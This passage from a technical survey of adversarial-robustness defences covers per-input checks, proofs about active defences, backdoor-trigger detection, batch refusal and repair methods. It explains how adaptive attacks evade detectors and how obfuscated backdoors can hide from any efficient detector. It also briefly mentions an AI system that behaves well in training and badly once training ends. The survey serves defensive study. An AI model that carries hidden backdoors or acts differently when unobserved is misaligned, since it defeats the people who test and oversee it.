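Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that their results are for the worst case. An average-case result would be more useful, but it would need assumptions about the data, and such proofs exist only for special settings, some of them based on cryptography. They argue that similar gaps have mattered elsewhere, since formulas with "there exists" followed by "for all" are much harder to solve in practice than ordinary 3SAT formulas. They expect the gap to matter in practice for neural networks too, which can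 learn functions as complex as logical formulas.

The success of ordinary attacks weakens this reply. Finding an adversarial example is NP-complete, yet gradient attacks find one for practically every CIFAR-10 image when the network has only ordinary training. If NP-completeness doesn't protect such networks, Σ2P-completeness alone is weak evidence that any particular network with a check is secure. The comparison with logical formulas makes it plausible that fooling a check takes more work than attacking the same model without one, but it doesn't establish how much more.

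The experiments by Chen and colleagues come closest to measuring this. Their strongest attack for obtaining wrong answers is a heuristic for the attacker's two-part problem. The defender's search was also a heuristic, so the experiments did not test the theorem's setting. They show that a check that uses little compute and a small search radius makes the attacker's task only modestly harder.

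## Other proofs about defenders who compute after seeing the input

Counter-Attack uses its extra computation to search around each incoming input. Other researchers have asked more generally what a defender gains by computing after an input arrives. In several of their results, the attacker can send any input, so the defender cannot rely on a search radius.

### Published models and active defences

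Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study attackers and defenders with limited resources. (The paper first appeared in April 2025 and got its present title in a revision of October 2026.) They measure computing power by circuit size, the number of elementary logic operations, which is roughly the same as running time. Their three main definitions are:

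- In a published-model defence, the defender trains a model and a rule for flagging inputs, and shows both to the attacker. Only the rule's random choices stay secret. The published model then answers whatever the attacker sends.
- In an active defence, the defender also publishes a model and a rule, but computes the answers in a second phase, after the attacker's inputs have arrived. This phase may use new data as well as more computation.
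- A transferable attack produces inputs that every defender up to a given size often gets wrong and cannot tell apart from ordinary inputs.

A flag means less here than in the per-input check. Gluch and colleagues compare the share of inputs flagged in an attacker's batch with the share flagged in an ordinary batch. A defence succeeds against an attacker if it answers most of the attacker's inputs correctly or if the two flag rates differ by a set amount. A defence that flags 10% of ordinary inputs and 12% of an attacker's can therefore succeed even though 88% of the attacker's inputs pass. It can also succeed by flagging the attacker's inputs less often than ordinary ones, and the definition sets no limit on false alarms. Tramèr's equivalence between detectors and classifiers concerns verdicts on single inputs, so it does not apply here.

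### Classification: an attack or a defence

For classification, Gluch and colleagues prove that every task that a small circuit can learn has at least one of the following, where S is a resource budget and the sizes ignore logarithmic factors:

- a transferable attack of size about S that works against every defender of size about √S;
- a published-model defence of size about S that works against every attacker of size about √S.

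If S is a trillion operations, √S is a million. One side can always win with roughly the square of the other's resources, but the theorem doesn't establish which side that is for a given task.

The square comes from the proof, which treats the contest as a game where each player picks a circuit of size about √S. A classical theorem shows that each player has a best way of choosing at random among these circuits. A later result shows that choosing at random among only about √S of them does nearly as well. A single circuit that contains all of this smaller set has size about √S × √S = S.

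If the game favours the attacker, this combined circuit is the transferable attack. If it favours the defender, the defender publishes an ordinary classifier and tosses a secret coin to choose the flagging rule. The rule either copies the combined circuit's flags or flags every input on which the combined circuit and the published classifier disagree. When the two disagree, at least one is wrong, because each input has only one correct label.

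The defence this theorem guarantees can be very weak. For a classifier wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs, the defence only has to get less than 25% of an attacker's inputs wrong or have flag rates that differ by at least 0.005 percentage points. If the defence flags about 10% of inputs, an operator would need more than 100 million inputs to distinguish a 0.005-point difference from chance.

Gluch and colleagues also give a simple task for each case. In the task with a transferable attack, an ordinary input contains an unencrypted bit next to an encrypted copy of it, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. A model can label every ordinary input correctly by reading the unencrypted bit. The attacker encrypts a random bit and puts an independently chosen random bit next to it. Without the key, no efficient defender can distinguish this input from an ordinary one or guess its label much better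 than chance.

In the task with a defence, the label changes from 0 to 1 at an unknown point on a number line. If the defender has seen label 0 at 40 and label 1 at 45, both labels are possible for any number in between, so the rule flags those numbers. The model can't be wrong anywhere else, however powerful the attacker is.

### Generative tasks: where a new answer helps

In a generative task, such as writing a poem, the same input can have many correct answers. Gluch and colleagues construct a generative task on which an active defence succeeds and every published-model defence within certain resource limits fails. The proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions.

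The task uses a long calculation that nobody can speed up much by running parts of it in parallel. A question at level ℓ contains the state of the calculation after ℓ steps, with a short proof that the state is right. A correct answer is any state at level ℓ + √ℓ or above, again with a proof. Half of all ordinary questions are at level 1, a quarter at level 2, and fewer than one in a million above level 20. A model that stores a few later states can therefore answer nearly all ordinary questions.

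The attacker asks the published model a low-level question and then uses each answer as the next question. From level 10,000, a correct answer leads to level 10,100 or higher, and about 2,000 correct answers in a row lead to level 1,000,000. If the defender could run only a million steps in training, the model must fail at some point, and the attacker records the question on which it failed.

The attacker encrypts this question because its high level would otherwise make it stand out. Half of all ordinary questions are also encrypted, and the flagging rule can't determine an encrypted question's level. To match the ordinary mix, the attacker sends the hard encrypted question half the time and an ordinary unencrypted one otherwise. The published model gets about a quarter or more of these inputs wrong, while the flag rate barely changes.

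An active defender takes the state in the attacker's question and continues the calculation from there. At level 1,000,000 this takes only 1,000 more steps. If the question is encrypted, the defender uses fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it. The attacker can't evade this defense by asking about a much higher level, because reaching one would take more steps than the attacker can perform.

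In general, a defender who uses S units of computation for training needs only about √S more for each answer to withstand attackers whose size is any fixed multiple of S. Every published-model defence of size S fails against some attacker whose size is about √S times the computation needed to run the published model once. (These bounds omit factors that depend on the length of the input, and the exact exponent is slightly above one half.) This task also has no transferable attack of size S, so the either-or result for classification does not hold here. It is still unknown whether that result would hold for generative tasks if one side had a larger advantage.

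The theorem covers only published models that take less than about √S computation to run. The active defender's second phase uses no secrets, so a defender who could publish a model that takes more computation could publish that procedure and be just as safe. The result therefore shows that using more computation on each input helps, whether or not the defender withholds the method until the attack arrives.

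In a second task, the defender benefits from new data. The task's levels count digital signatures, which a party can get only from examples. A defender with K training examples needs 4√K fresh examples per question to withstand attackers who have seen up to K/4 examples. Every efficient published model trained on K examples fails, even if it takes a lot of compute to run.

The proof of this strict advantage covers generative tasks, not image classifiers. For classification, Gluch and colleagues show how to turn any active defence into a published-model defence about as large as the training and answering phases combined. Its flagging rule repeats the active defender's computation and flags an input if the result differs from the published model's label. This fails for generative tasks because two different answers may both be right.

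The per-input check belongs with the published-model defences because the operator fixes all its settings in advance and it can only withhold an answer, even though most of its computation happens after an input arrives. In the two generative tasks, no flagging rule within the resource limits is enough, and the successful defender computes a better answer. The 2025 version of the paper presented this as a contrast between detection and mitigation, which means answering correctly despite the attack. It proved that the two are equivalent for classification, and that on the two generative tasks a defender can mitigate attacks but not detect them.

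Gluch and colleagues offer their theorem as formal support for experiments in which reasoning models became harder to attack when they computed for longer. But they acknowledge that their active defender performs a separate, certified calculation without using the published model, so the theorem doesn't describe a model that computes for longer.

### Recognising a backdoor trigger

A backdoor makes a model misbehave on particular inputs, called triggers. Earlier work had shown that an attacker can hide a backdoor so well that nobody can find it by examining the model alone. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender can still recognise the trigger when it arrives. They define a game for functions that label inputs 0 or 1:

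1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a function f* from the same class that differs from f at the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with a new random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

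The defender sees a full description of the function and can use it to label random inputs. The trigger must be random because an attacker who knew it before choosing f could choose an f that treats that input as an exception, then remove the exception to get f*. The defender would then see an ordinary function with an ordinary input.

With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class, a standard measure of its richness. It is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. Functions that switch from 0 to 1 somewhere on a line have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single point either label, but with two points they can never label the left one 1 and the right one 0. For a class of VC dimension d, the defender's lowest possible probability of losing is proportional to

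d · ε,

up to the 50% that comes from guessing.

The defender relearns the function. The defender uses the received function to label a random sample of inputs, runs a learning algorithm on this sample to predict the label of the suspicious input, and repeats this with new samples. If most predictions differ from the function's label for that input, the defender reports a trigger. With d = 100 and a backdoor that affects one input in 100,000, each sample can contain about 20,000 inputs and still have at most a 20% chance of including one that the backdoor changed. With the constants in the proof, the defender then has at most about a 1.5% chance of losing.

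The strategy fails for larger backdoors. If a class can label 100 points in every combination and only those points occur as inputs, the labels of 99 of them contain no information about the last. An attacker can undetectably change that label, and the backdoor affects 1% of inputs.

The learning algorithm in this proof takes exponential time. If a class has an efficient learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead, which makes the defence efficient too. A class can also have an efficient defence without being efficiently learnable, at least in a model of computation where all programs can consult the same random function. Christiano and colleagues show this by building a class of random-looking functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. Any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so no other function in the class is close enough to f for the attacker to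 use as f*. They conjecture that standard cryptographic assumptions would give a similar example without the shared random function.

They also found a more natural class in which defence is faster than any learning algorithm. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and ends at a leaf that holds the label. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf 30 tests deep receives about one input in a billion. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million ends up that deep. A backdoor that changes few labels has to use deep leaves, so the defender only needs to check the depth of the leaf that the suspicious input reaches, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

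Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can detect the trigger noticeably better than by guessing when the model can be any polynomial-size circuit. The attacker starts with a circuit whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. To add the backdoor, the attacker builds in a modified key that gives no information about the output at the trigger, and stores the opposite label for that input. An obfuscator then scrambles the circuit to hide the exception from the defender. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient detector can work for all networks. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, but find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in a looser sense.

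### Refusing with the whole batch in view

An attacker who finds one wrongly labelled input that a per-input check accepts can send it a million times. The check will accept every copy because it evaluates each input separately. A defender who sees all the inputs together can notice that they are suspiciously concentrated.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove a guarantee based on this idea in *Beyond Perturbations*. The defender trains a classifier on n labelled examples. An attacker with unlimited computing power then chooses any n test inputs, knowing the classifier, the training data and the true labels. Finally, the defender examines the whole unlabelled batch and decides which inputs to answer.

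Their algorithm, Rejectron, looks for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the training data but disagrees with it on many inputs in the batch. It refuses every input on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers. Suppose label 1 applies to an unknown interval on a line, and the training examples have label 1 from 3 to 7 and label 0 at 9. The interval could end anywhere between 7 and 9. If 500 test inputs fall in that gap, the algorithm refuses them. If only two do, it may answer them, since they can add at most two errors.

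For a class of VC dimension d, the share of test inputs answered wrongly and the share of ordinary inputs refused add up to at most about

√(d/n),

apart from logarithmic factors. With d = 100 and a million examples this is about 1%, compared with about 0.01% for ordinary learning, where training and test inputs come from the same source. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. The guarantee assumes that some classifier in the class labels every input correctly. It puts no fixed limit on how much of the attacker's batch the defender refuses, and if the batch looks nothing like the training data, the defender may have to refuse all of it.

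The theory has not translated well to deep networks. Palumbo and colleagues report that a version of this method reached 14.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255. It did so with its best setting, which refused no inputs. With other settings, robust accuracy was close to zero.

Palumbo and colleagues instead combine access to the batch with the per-input check, and assume the attacker can change each input only slightly. They train a network to be correct and robust on the training data and locally robust at the unlabelled test inputs. They then search around each test input with projected gradient descent and refuse the input if they find a nearby point that the network labels differently. On CIFAR-10 their search radius was 2/255, a quarter of the attack radius.

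| Defence, all with small networks on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.8% |
| Adversarial training with the per-input check | 63.4% |
| Best earlier method using the test batch, no refusals | 54.1% |
| Method of Goldwasser and colleagues | 14.5% |
| Method of Palumbo and colleagues | 73.9% |

The best ordinary classifier in their comparison had 66.6% robust accuracy. The current RobustBench leader does about as well as their method without refusing any inputs, but it uses a much larger network.

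Most of the improvement came from the check. Removing it lowered the method's robust accuracy from 73.9% to 51.6%, while keeping the check but not training on the test inputs lowered accuracy only to 72.5%. That is still about nine points above adversarial training with the same kind of check, probably in part because the defender in the batch setting trains the final network after the attack, using private random choices, so the attacker has to prepare the attack on substitute networks.

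The attack in these tests simulates the defender's training, attacks the resulting network, and repeats this for ten rounds. It was more effective than AutoAttack, which left 75.6% robust accuracy. However, the same researchers designed both the attack and the defence, and inventors' own adaptive attacks have often been too weak. The defence also takes a lot of computation, since the operator has to train a network for every batch while users wait.

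Palumbo and colleagues also prove a guarantee for an idealised version with an exact search and a search radius of one third of the attack radius. Its error bound shrinks roughly as d/n, so halving the bound takes about twice as many examples, whereas the bound of Goldwasser and colleagues requires four times as many. The proof assumes that some classifier in the class is perfectly robust at two thirds of the attack radius. Earlier theory for batches without refusals needed perfect robustness at twice the attack radius. But the algorithm may not find any classifier that meets its conditions, in which case the proof guarantees nothing.

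### What each proof assumes about the attacker

| Result | What the attacker chooses | Limit on the attacker's computation | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-Attack's guarantee | A change to one input, up to the search radius | None | An exact search |
| Gluch and colleagues, active defence | Any input | A fixed multiple of the defender's training budget | Time or data to compute a new answer |
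| Christiano and colleagues | The model, but not the trigger | None | Random inputs labelled by the suspect model |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Every input in a batch | None | The whole batch before answering |
| Palumbo and colleagues | A small change to each input in a batch | None | The whole batch and an exact search |

The argument that fooling Counter-Attack is Σ2P-hard relies on the attacker's limited computing power. Among the other proofs, only the one for the active defence does too. Both arguments use tasks built for the proof rather than photographs.

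The trigger in the game of Christiano and colleagues is random, which rules out the usual attacker in this field, who leaves the model alone and chooses the input. A random trigger also fits poorly with the problem that motivated their work, an AI system that behaves well in training but badly when it notices that training is over, because the cue it notices is not drawn at random. They add that a defence based on relearning the model is unsatisfying in this case, because a similar learning process produced the bad behaviour.

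Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee makes the fewest assumptions about the attacker, but the defender has to wait for a batch of inputs. They suggest a detector of offensive images that runs once a day and flags pictures for inspection after the service has accepted them. The method wouldn't suit a car that has to read a road sign while driving.

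## Detectors that measure how easily an input is attacked

On an ordinarily trained network, almost every image lies close to a decision boundary, so a per-input check at the usual search radius would reject nearly all of them. Several detectors still attack each input to such a network, but flag only the inputs that are unusually easy to attack. These detectors assume that most attacks search for a small change and stop once the label changes, which leaves the altered image just past the boundary, while unaltered images usually lie farther from it.

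An adversarial image can be much easier to attack than the original image. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, altered CIFAR-10 images with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The changes had an average L2 length of 0.157. When the researchers attacked the altered images, a further change averaging only 0.0003 changed the label again.

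Worzyk and Kramer proposed detecting attacks in this way in 2018, according to Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*. (Despite the name, this is a different method from Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack.)

### Two reasons to flag an input near a boundary

Rottmann and colleagues flag an input if a second attack can change its label within a set distance. This amounts to a per-input check with a heuristic search and a tiny search radius. On CIFAR-10, the most accurate L2 radius was about 0.008, at which the detector caught 96.1% of Carlini-Wagner attacks and flagged 3.8% of honest images. (The text of their appendix mentions far fewer errors, but these figures come from their table and match the overall accuracy they report.)

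Even with an exact search, the symmetry proof would cover only changes of up to 0.008 at this radius, about a sixtieth of the usual L2 benchmark. Most attacks in the test probably changed the image by much more. The detector caught them because they had stopped near the boundary, not because the original image lay within the search radius.

The earlier number line, where negative numbers have label A and all others have label B, shows the difference. A detector with a radius of 0.05 accepts an unmodified input of −0.4 and flags it if an attacker moves it to 0.01. But if the attacker moves it further, to 0.1, the detector accepts it with the wrong label. A detector with a radius of 1 flags 0.1, as the symmetry proof guarantees, but it also flags the unmodified −0.4. The smaller radius avoids that false alarm, but it catches only attacks that stop within 0.05 of the boundary between the labels.

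### Distance, time or number of steps

A detector can also measure the effort an attack takes instead of the distance. *Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) began with an existing score that estimates the margin. The score averaged 3.56 for unaltered handwritten digits and 0.0004 for digits altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack. But computing it took about 450 seconds for a digit and 1,150 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image.

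Attacking the input is much faster, and an input with a small margin usually takes fewer steps. Zhao and colleagues therefore count the steps until the label changes. They rejected running time because it depends on the computer and on what else is running, and single-step attacks because they take about the same amount of computation on every input. Their main detector uses the basic iterative method, a close relative of projected gradient descent. Other detectors use an attack that changes only a few pixels, or one that uses only the model's output labels.

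To set the threshold, they attack 1,000 honest images and calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the number of steps. An input that takes n steps then has the score

z = (n − μ)/σ.

The detector flags the input if z is below about −1.28, which gives a false-alarm rate of 10% on clean images. If the step counts do not follow a bell curve, a transformation first brings them closer to one. This method needs no examples of attacks. An alternative compares the input's step count with those of known clean and attacked images and takes a majority vote among the 100 closest.

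The table shows how the basic iterative method performed when Zhao and colleagues counted queries to the model. For the first two datasets, they set the thresholds so that the false-alarm rate matched an earlier detector's.

| Dataset | Average queries, attacked images | Average queries, honest images | Threshold | Attacks detected | Honest images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 148 | 122 | 99.8% | Up to 10.3% |
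| CIFAR-10 | 14 | 65 | 35 | 93.0% | Up to 26.0% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 4 | 2 | 95.2% | 10.4% |

The check takes little compute, especially on ImageNet, but its false-alarm rates are high. In the earlier example, where one input in 10,000 is an attack, a 10% false-alarm rate would mean that only about one in 1,000 flagged inputs is an attack.

Detection also depends on how the attacker altered the image, and attacks that make the smallest changes are the easiest to detect in this way. Zhao and colleagues report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random attacked image looks more suspicious to the detector than a random unaltered one, so guessing gives 50%. On one CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC was 99.8% for the Carlini-Wagner attack but only 71.2% for an attack that takes a single large step and isn't designed to stay near the decision boundary.

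### A proof for the Carlini-Wagner attack

Rottmann and colleagues proved that this kind of detection becomes perfect in the limit for one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Starting from an image x₀, this attack tries to minimise

‖x − x₀‖² + a · max(lead of the original label, 0),

where the lead is the score of the original label minus the highest other score, and a is a large constant. Once the image has crossed the boundary, the second term is zero. The only way to lower the total is then to move back towards x₀, so a successful attack converges to a point x* on the boundary.

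Suppose the attacker stops at a distance of less than ε from x*. The proof shows that a second attack from there stays within 3ε of x* until the label changes, so it moves the image by less than

ε + 3ε = 4ε.

As the first attack runs for longer, ε and the length of the second attack both shrink towards zero. A clean image's distance from the boundary stays fixed at a positive value, so the AUROC approaches 100%.

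The proof covers L2 attacks on ReLU networks and requires small enough steps, a large enough value of a, and usable gradients near the boundary. It also requires the attacker to keep reducing the change, which an attacker who knows about the detector has no reason to do. The symmetry proof makes no such assumption about the attacker's method.

In experiments with 1,000 steps per attack, the AUROC with L2 distances was 99.1% on CIFAR-10 and 96.0% on ImageNet. The best result, 99.73%, came from an ImageNet test in which the two attacks used different distances. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. With L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, the most accurate threshold detected 98.2% of attacks but also flagged 16% of benign images.

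Rottmann and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker, and they explicitly do not claim that the detector is impossible to bypass. They left attacks that continue past the boundary to future work.

### Inputs deeper inside the wrong class

An attacker can evade these detectors by moving an image deeper into the wrong class, where changing its label takes as much effort as for an unmodified image. The extra distance may be small. As shown earlier, an attack that gets past an exact search of radius ε must move an image with margin m by more than m + ε. For a margin of 0.157 and a search radius of 0.008, this lower limit is 0.165, about 5% more than without a detector, though a real attack may need a larger change.

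Zhao and colleagues tested the Carlini-Wagner attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images. The attack has a confidence setting, which makes it continue until the wrong label leads by a chosen amount. Raising the setting from 0 to 6 doubled the average L2 change from 0.41 to 0.82 and increased the average number of steps needed to attack the altered images again from 1.4 to 24.5.

They varied this setting to test their detector against an adaptive attacker, with the threshold set for 10% false alarms. On handwritten digits, the detector caught every attack at settings up to 15 and about 97% at 20, the highest they tried. The experiment therefore stopped at about the point where the attack began to work, although the attacker could still have made larger changes. The average L2 change was 2.53 at a setting of 8 and was growing by about 0.1 per unit. At that rate, it would reach about 3.7 at a setting of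 20, less than half the test's limit of 8.4.

Zhao and colleagues then added an autoencoder, a network that reproduces each image, and flagged the images it reproduced badly. This caught the larger changes that the first detector missed, and no attack got past both detectors. However, the attacks were not designed to fool the autoencoder.

They also combined the detector with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The attack succeeded on 72% of images at a setting of 0 without the detector, and on at most 3% at any setting with it. These tests used the same setting for every image. A real attacker could choose the best setting for each image and would succeed at least as often.

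Zhao and colleagues considered an attacker who includes the step count directly in the attack's objective, but dismissed this as infeasible because the count has no gradient. Another detector's record suggests that the lack of a gradient is weak protection.

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, also count attack steps, but they flag an image if an attack needs too many to change its label. They argue that a natural image nearly always has a decision boundary nearby that a gradient attack can find quickly, even though random noise rarely changes the image's label. Their defence therefore also flags an image if random noise changes the model's output too much.

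The noise test was enough to catch attackers who ignored the defence. When an attacker also optimised the image to withstand noise, the image moved deeper into the wrong class, and the step count detected it. Against Yu and colleagues' own adaptive attacks on an ImageNet network, the defence still detected 49% of altered images in the worst case, at a false-alarm rate of 20%. They report that earlier detectors caught none under the same conditions.

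Honest images are harder to attack than some adversarial images and easier to attack than others, so the two premises are compatible. Honest images lie farther from the decision boundary than images whose attackers stopped as soon as they crossed it, but closer than images that attackers have made very resistant to noise. A detector can reject images that are too close to the boundary or too far from it, but it has to accept the range in between, where honest images lie. The defence works only if attackers cannot place misclassified images in that range.

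Tramèr and colleagues attacked Yu and colleagues' defence under the limits its designers had set. They reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the defence detected none of the altered images. The step count in this defence had no usable gradient.

### Repairing the input

Some defences use the extra computation to recover the right label instead of refusing to answer. Those that Croce and colleagues re-tested either clean the image, for example by making it more probable under a generative model, or adjust the network's parameters or activations.

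The table lists the nine defences tested on CIFAR-10 against L∞ changes of up to 8/255 (2/255 for the second defence). The last column gives the robust accuracy of the same network without the defence.

| Design | What it changes | Computation | Published | Re-measured | Without defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer that solves a differential equation | Model | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
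| Corrections to each layer's output | Model | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Hand-designed objective, with noise | Input | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Hand-designed objective, without noise | Input | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Self-supervised objective | Input | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Learned objective, one gradient step | Input | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Learned objective, separate network | Input | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
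| Up to 40 gradient steps, with extra images | Input | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Generative model | Input | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The re-measured accuracies are about 5 to 52 percentage points lower than the published ones. Four defences improved their networks, all of which started with less than 8% robust accuracy. The five networks that were already fairly robust stayed the same or got worse.

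The first row shows how a weak test can hide this. The defence's inventors attacked the original network and tested the defended one on the resulting images. But their attack tool returns the unaltered image whenever it fails, and the original network was robust, so most of the test images had not been altered. On a sample of 1,000 images, this method gave a robust accuracy of 60.9%. When Croce and colleagues altered every image, it fell to 52.2%.

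These defences never reject an input, so they have no false-alarm rate. Croce and colleagues designed their attacks knowing everything about each defence except its random choices.

Morimoto and colleagues repair only the images that a separate detector has flagged. They point out that it would be dangerous for a car to ignore an altered stop sign or to stop at every suspicious sign. Their method attacks the flagged image until its label changes, then returns the new label. If the attacker stopped just past the decision boundary, the nearest different label is usually the original one.

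When the model had labelled an image correctly before it was altered, the method recovered that label at least 91% of the time for each of seven attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. These attacks aimed to produce any wrong label. Recovery is harder when the attacker chooses a label that the model considered unlikely, because the altered image may then be closer to a third label than to the original one.

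On CIFAR-10, the method undid 96% of single-step attacks aimed at the model's second-ranked class, but only 27% of those aimed at the third-ranked class and 12% of those aimed at the fifth. It did much better against the basic iterative method, which makes smaller changes, and still recovered about 85% of images moved to the fifth-ranked class. Rottmann and colleagues found a similar effect in 2020. Their second attack returned 99.94% of CIFAR-10 images to the original label after an untargeted attack, but only 73.32% after a targeted one.

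Morimoto and colleagues also tested their method with Attack as Defense as the detector. The false-alarm rate ranged from about 4% to 17%, depending on the dataset and the attack the detector used. One version for CIFAR-10 detected 95.3% of altered images and wrongly flagged 14.3% of unaltered ones. After repair, the system labelled about 90% of the altered images correctly.

A false alarm does more harm in this system than in one that refuses to answer. If the model has labelled a clean image correctly, changing the label always makes it wrong. In 10,000 inputs that include one attack, with a false-alarm rate of 14.3%, the system would correct about one label and make about 1,430 others wrong.

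None of these experiments included an attacker who knew about the detector or the repair step. The results for targeted attacks suggest that such an attacker could do well by placing the image next to a third label.

### Recent detectors with fewer false alarms

Some of the newest detectors have much lower false-alarm rates. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) protects CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with text descriptions. Its detector uses the internal activity that CLIP produces while classifying an image, without attacking the image. Three small networks score how suspicious this activity looks. The detector flags the image only if the average score is above a threshold and a separate linear classifier also labels the image as attacked. Wan and Yang trained the detector on 8,000 pairs of original and attacked images.

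They set the threshold on 50,000 clean images, aiming for a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%. Letting 50 of these images score above the threshold would often give a true rate above 0.1%, because the sample might contain unusually few high-scoring images. Their rule allows only 38, which keeps the chance that the true rate exceeds 0.1% below 5%. This guarantee assumes that the clean images the system receives come from the same source as the 50,000.

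On 100,000 other unattacked ImageNet images, the detector raised 27 false alarms, a rate of 0.027%. It caught 99.97% of successful attacks by projected gradient descent with an L∞ limit of 3/255, and at least 99.48% in each of four other tests. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, about a quarter of the detector's alarms would be correct.

At the same target, the best competing detector caught 95.56% of the gradient-descent attacks with 89 false alarms, but only 59.08% of the attacks made with a different loss function. Xu and colleagues' feature squeezing caught between 21% and 37%, depending on the attack, far less than in their own tests. The models and attacks differ, but part of the drop probably comes from the stricter limit on false alarms.

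Wan and Yang had full access to CLIP when they attacked it but did not try to fool the detector, so these detection rates do not apply to an adaptive attacker. Metzen and colleagues' detector also used a network's internal activity, and it failed when Carlini and Wagner designed attacks against it.

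## Inputs on which the model is wrong by a wide margin

A per-input check with an exact search can show that every point within the search radius gets the same label, but not that the label is right. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) states the same limit for robustness certificates in general. Certifying correctness would require knowing the true label when the input arrives, which would make the model unnecessary.

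### Right or wrong, robust or fragile

Each input falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the model labels it correctly and whether the model is locally robust around it. For unmodified CIFAR-10 images and a search radius of 8/255, the leading model's RobustBench scores give most of this breakdown.

| | Locally robust, so the check answers | Fragile, so the check flags |
|---|---|---|
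| Right label | 73.71% (correct answer) | 19.97% (false alarm) |
| Wrong label | w (accepted error) | 6.32% − w (useful flag) |

The check accepts a misclassified input exactly when the model is locally robust there. The share of such inputs, w, could be anything from 0 to 6.32%. Benchmarks don't determine w because robust accuracy counts only inputs that the model classifies both correctly and robustly. Tramèr's scoring rule counts these accepted errors as failures, but Marro and Lombardi's definition does not.

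The size of w determines whether the check makes answers more reliable when nobody is attacking. Without the check, 6.32% of the leader's answers are wrong. With it, the share of wrong answers among those the system gives is

w / (73.71% + w).

If the model were locally robust at all its errors, this would be 7.9%, and the check would make the answers less reliable. The check makes no difference to reliability when w is about 5%, because right and wrong labels then both pass about 79% of the time. It therefore helps on unattacked inputs only if wrong labels are fragile more often than right ones.

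### Margin and reported probability

A model is confidently wrong at an input if its label is wrong and the margin is larger than the search radius. Brau and colleagues give a bound that connects the margin with the probability that the model reports. Suppose that moving an input by an L2 distance of d never moves the model's list of scores by more than L·d. The margin is then at least

lead / (L·√2),

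where the lead is the gap between the highest score and the next. With two labels, a lead of 5 corresponds to a reported probability of 99.3%. If L is 1, the margin is at least 3.5. If L is 1,000, the bound guarantees only 0.0035, and a tiny change may be enough to switch the label.

Ordinary training does nothing to keep L small. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a normal CIFAR-10 network whose confidence averaged 94.9% on test images. After an attack with an L∞ limit of 0.1, the average rose to 100.0%, although nearly every attacked image was still within 0.1 of an image with a different label.

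An answer can also have a low probability but a wide margin, when one label is only slightly more probable than the others throughout a large region. A rule that refuses low-probability answers can therefore miss different errors from a rule that refuses narrow-margin answers. Marro and Lombardi remark that the margin could serve as a kind of confidence score but cannot be interpreted as a probability.

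### Ordinary mistakes

A model can be wrong by a wide margin on an input that no attacker has altered. If it has learned to associate blue backgrounds with airplanes, it may label a bird in the sky "airplane". Changing every pixel by 8/255 leaves the sky blue, so the model may keep the wrong label.

On the whole, though, misclassified images lie closer to a decision boundary than correctly classified ones. *RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) estimates L∞ margins with a fast gradient search and uses them to detect a model's errors. For an ordinarily trained network, the median margin was 0.23/255 for correctly classified images and 0.04/255 for misclassified ones. A randomly chosen correctly classified image had a larger margin than a randomly chosen misclassified one about 83% of the time. This is the closest recent measurement of w, but w may differ for the RobustBench leader, whose margins are far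 larger.

Medians also give little information about the worst cases. *Lightweight Machine Learning for Classifying Disaster-Related Social Media Posts* (2026) sorted a linear classifier's predictions into five equal groups by the top score's lead over the next, which for a linear model is closely tied to the distance from the boundary. Accuracy rose from 50.4% in the group with the smallest leads to 98.9% in the group with the largest, where about one post in 90 was still misclassified. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) perturbs the model instead of the input and reports that predictions surviving larger perturbations also tend to be right more often.

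On a harder task, a classifier that can abstain can still make many errors. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) ran their smoothed classifier on ImageNet with 100 noisy copies of each image. It labeled 65% of images correctly and abstained on 12%. For the other 23%, its predictions on the noisy copies agreed enough for it to answer, but it gave the wrong label.

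### Large changes and misleading certificates

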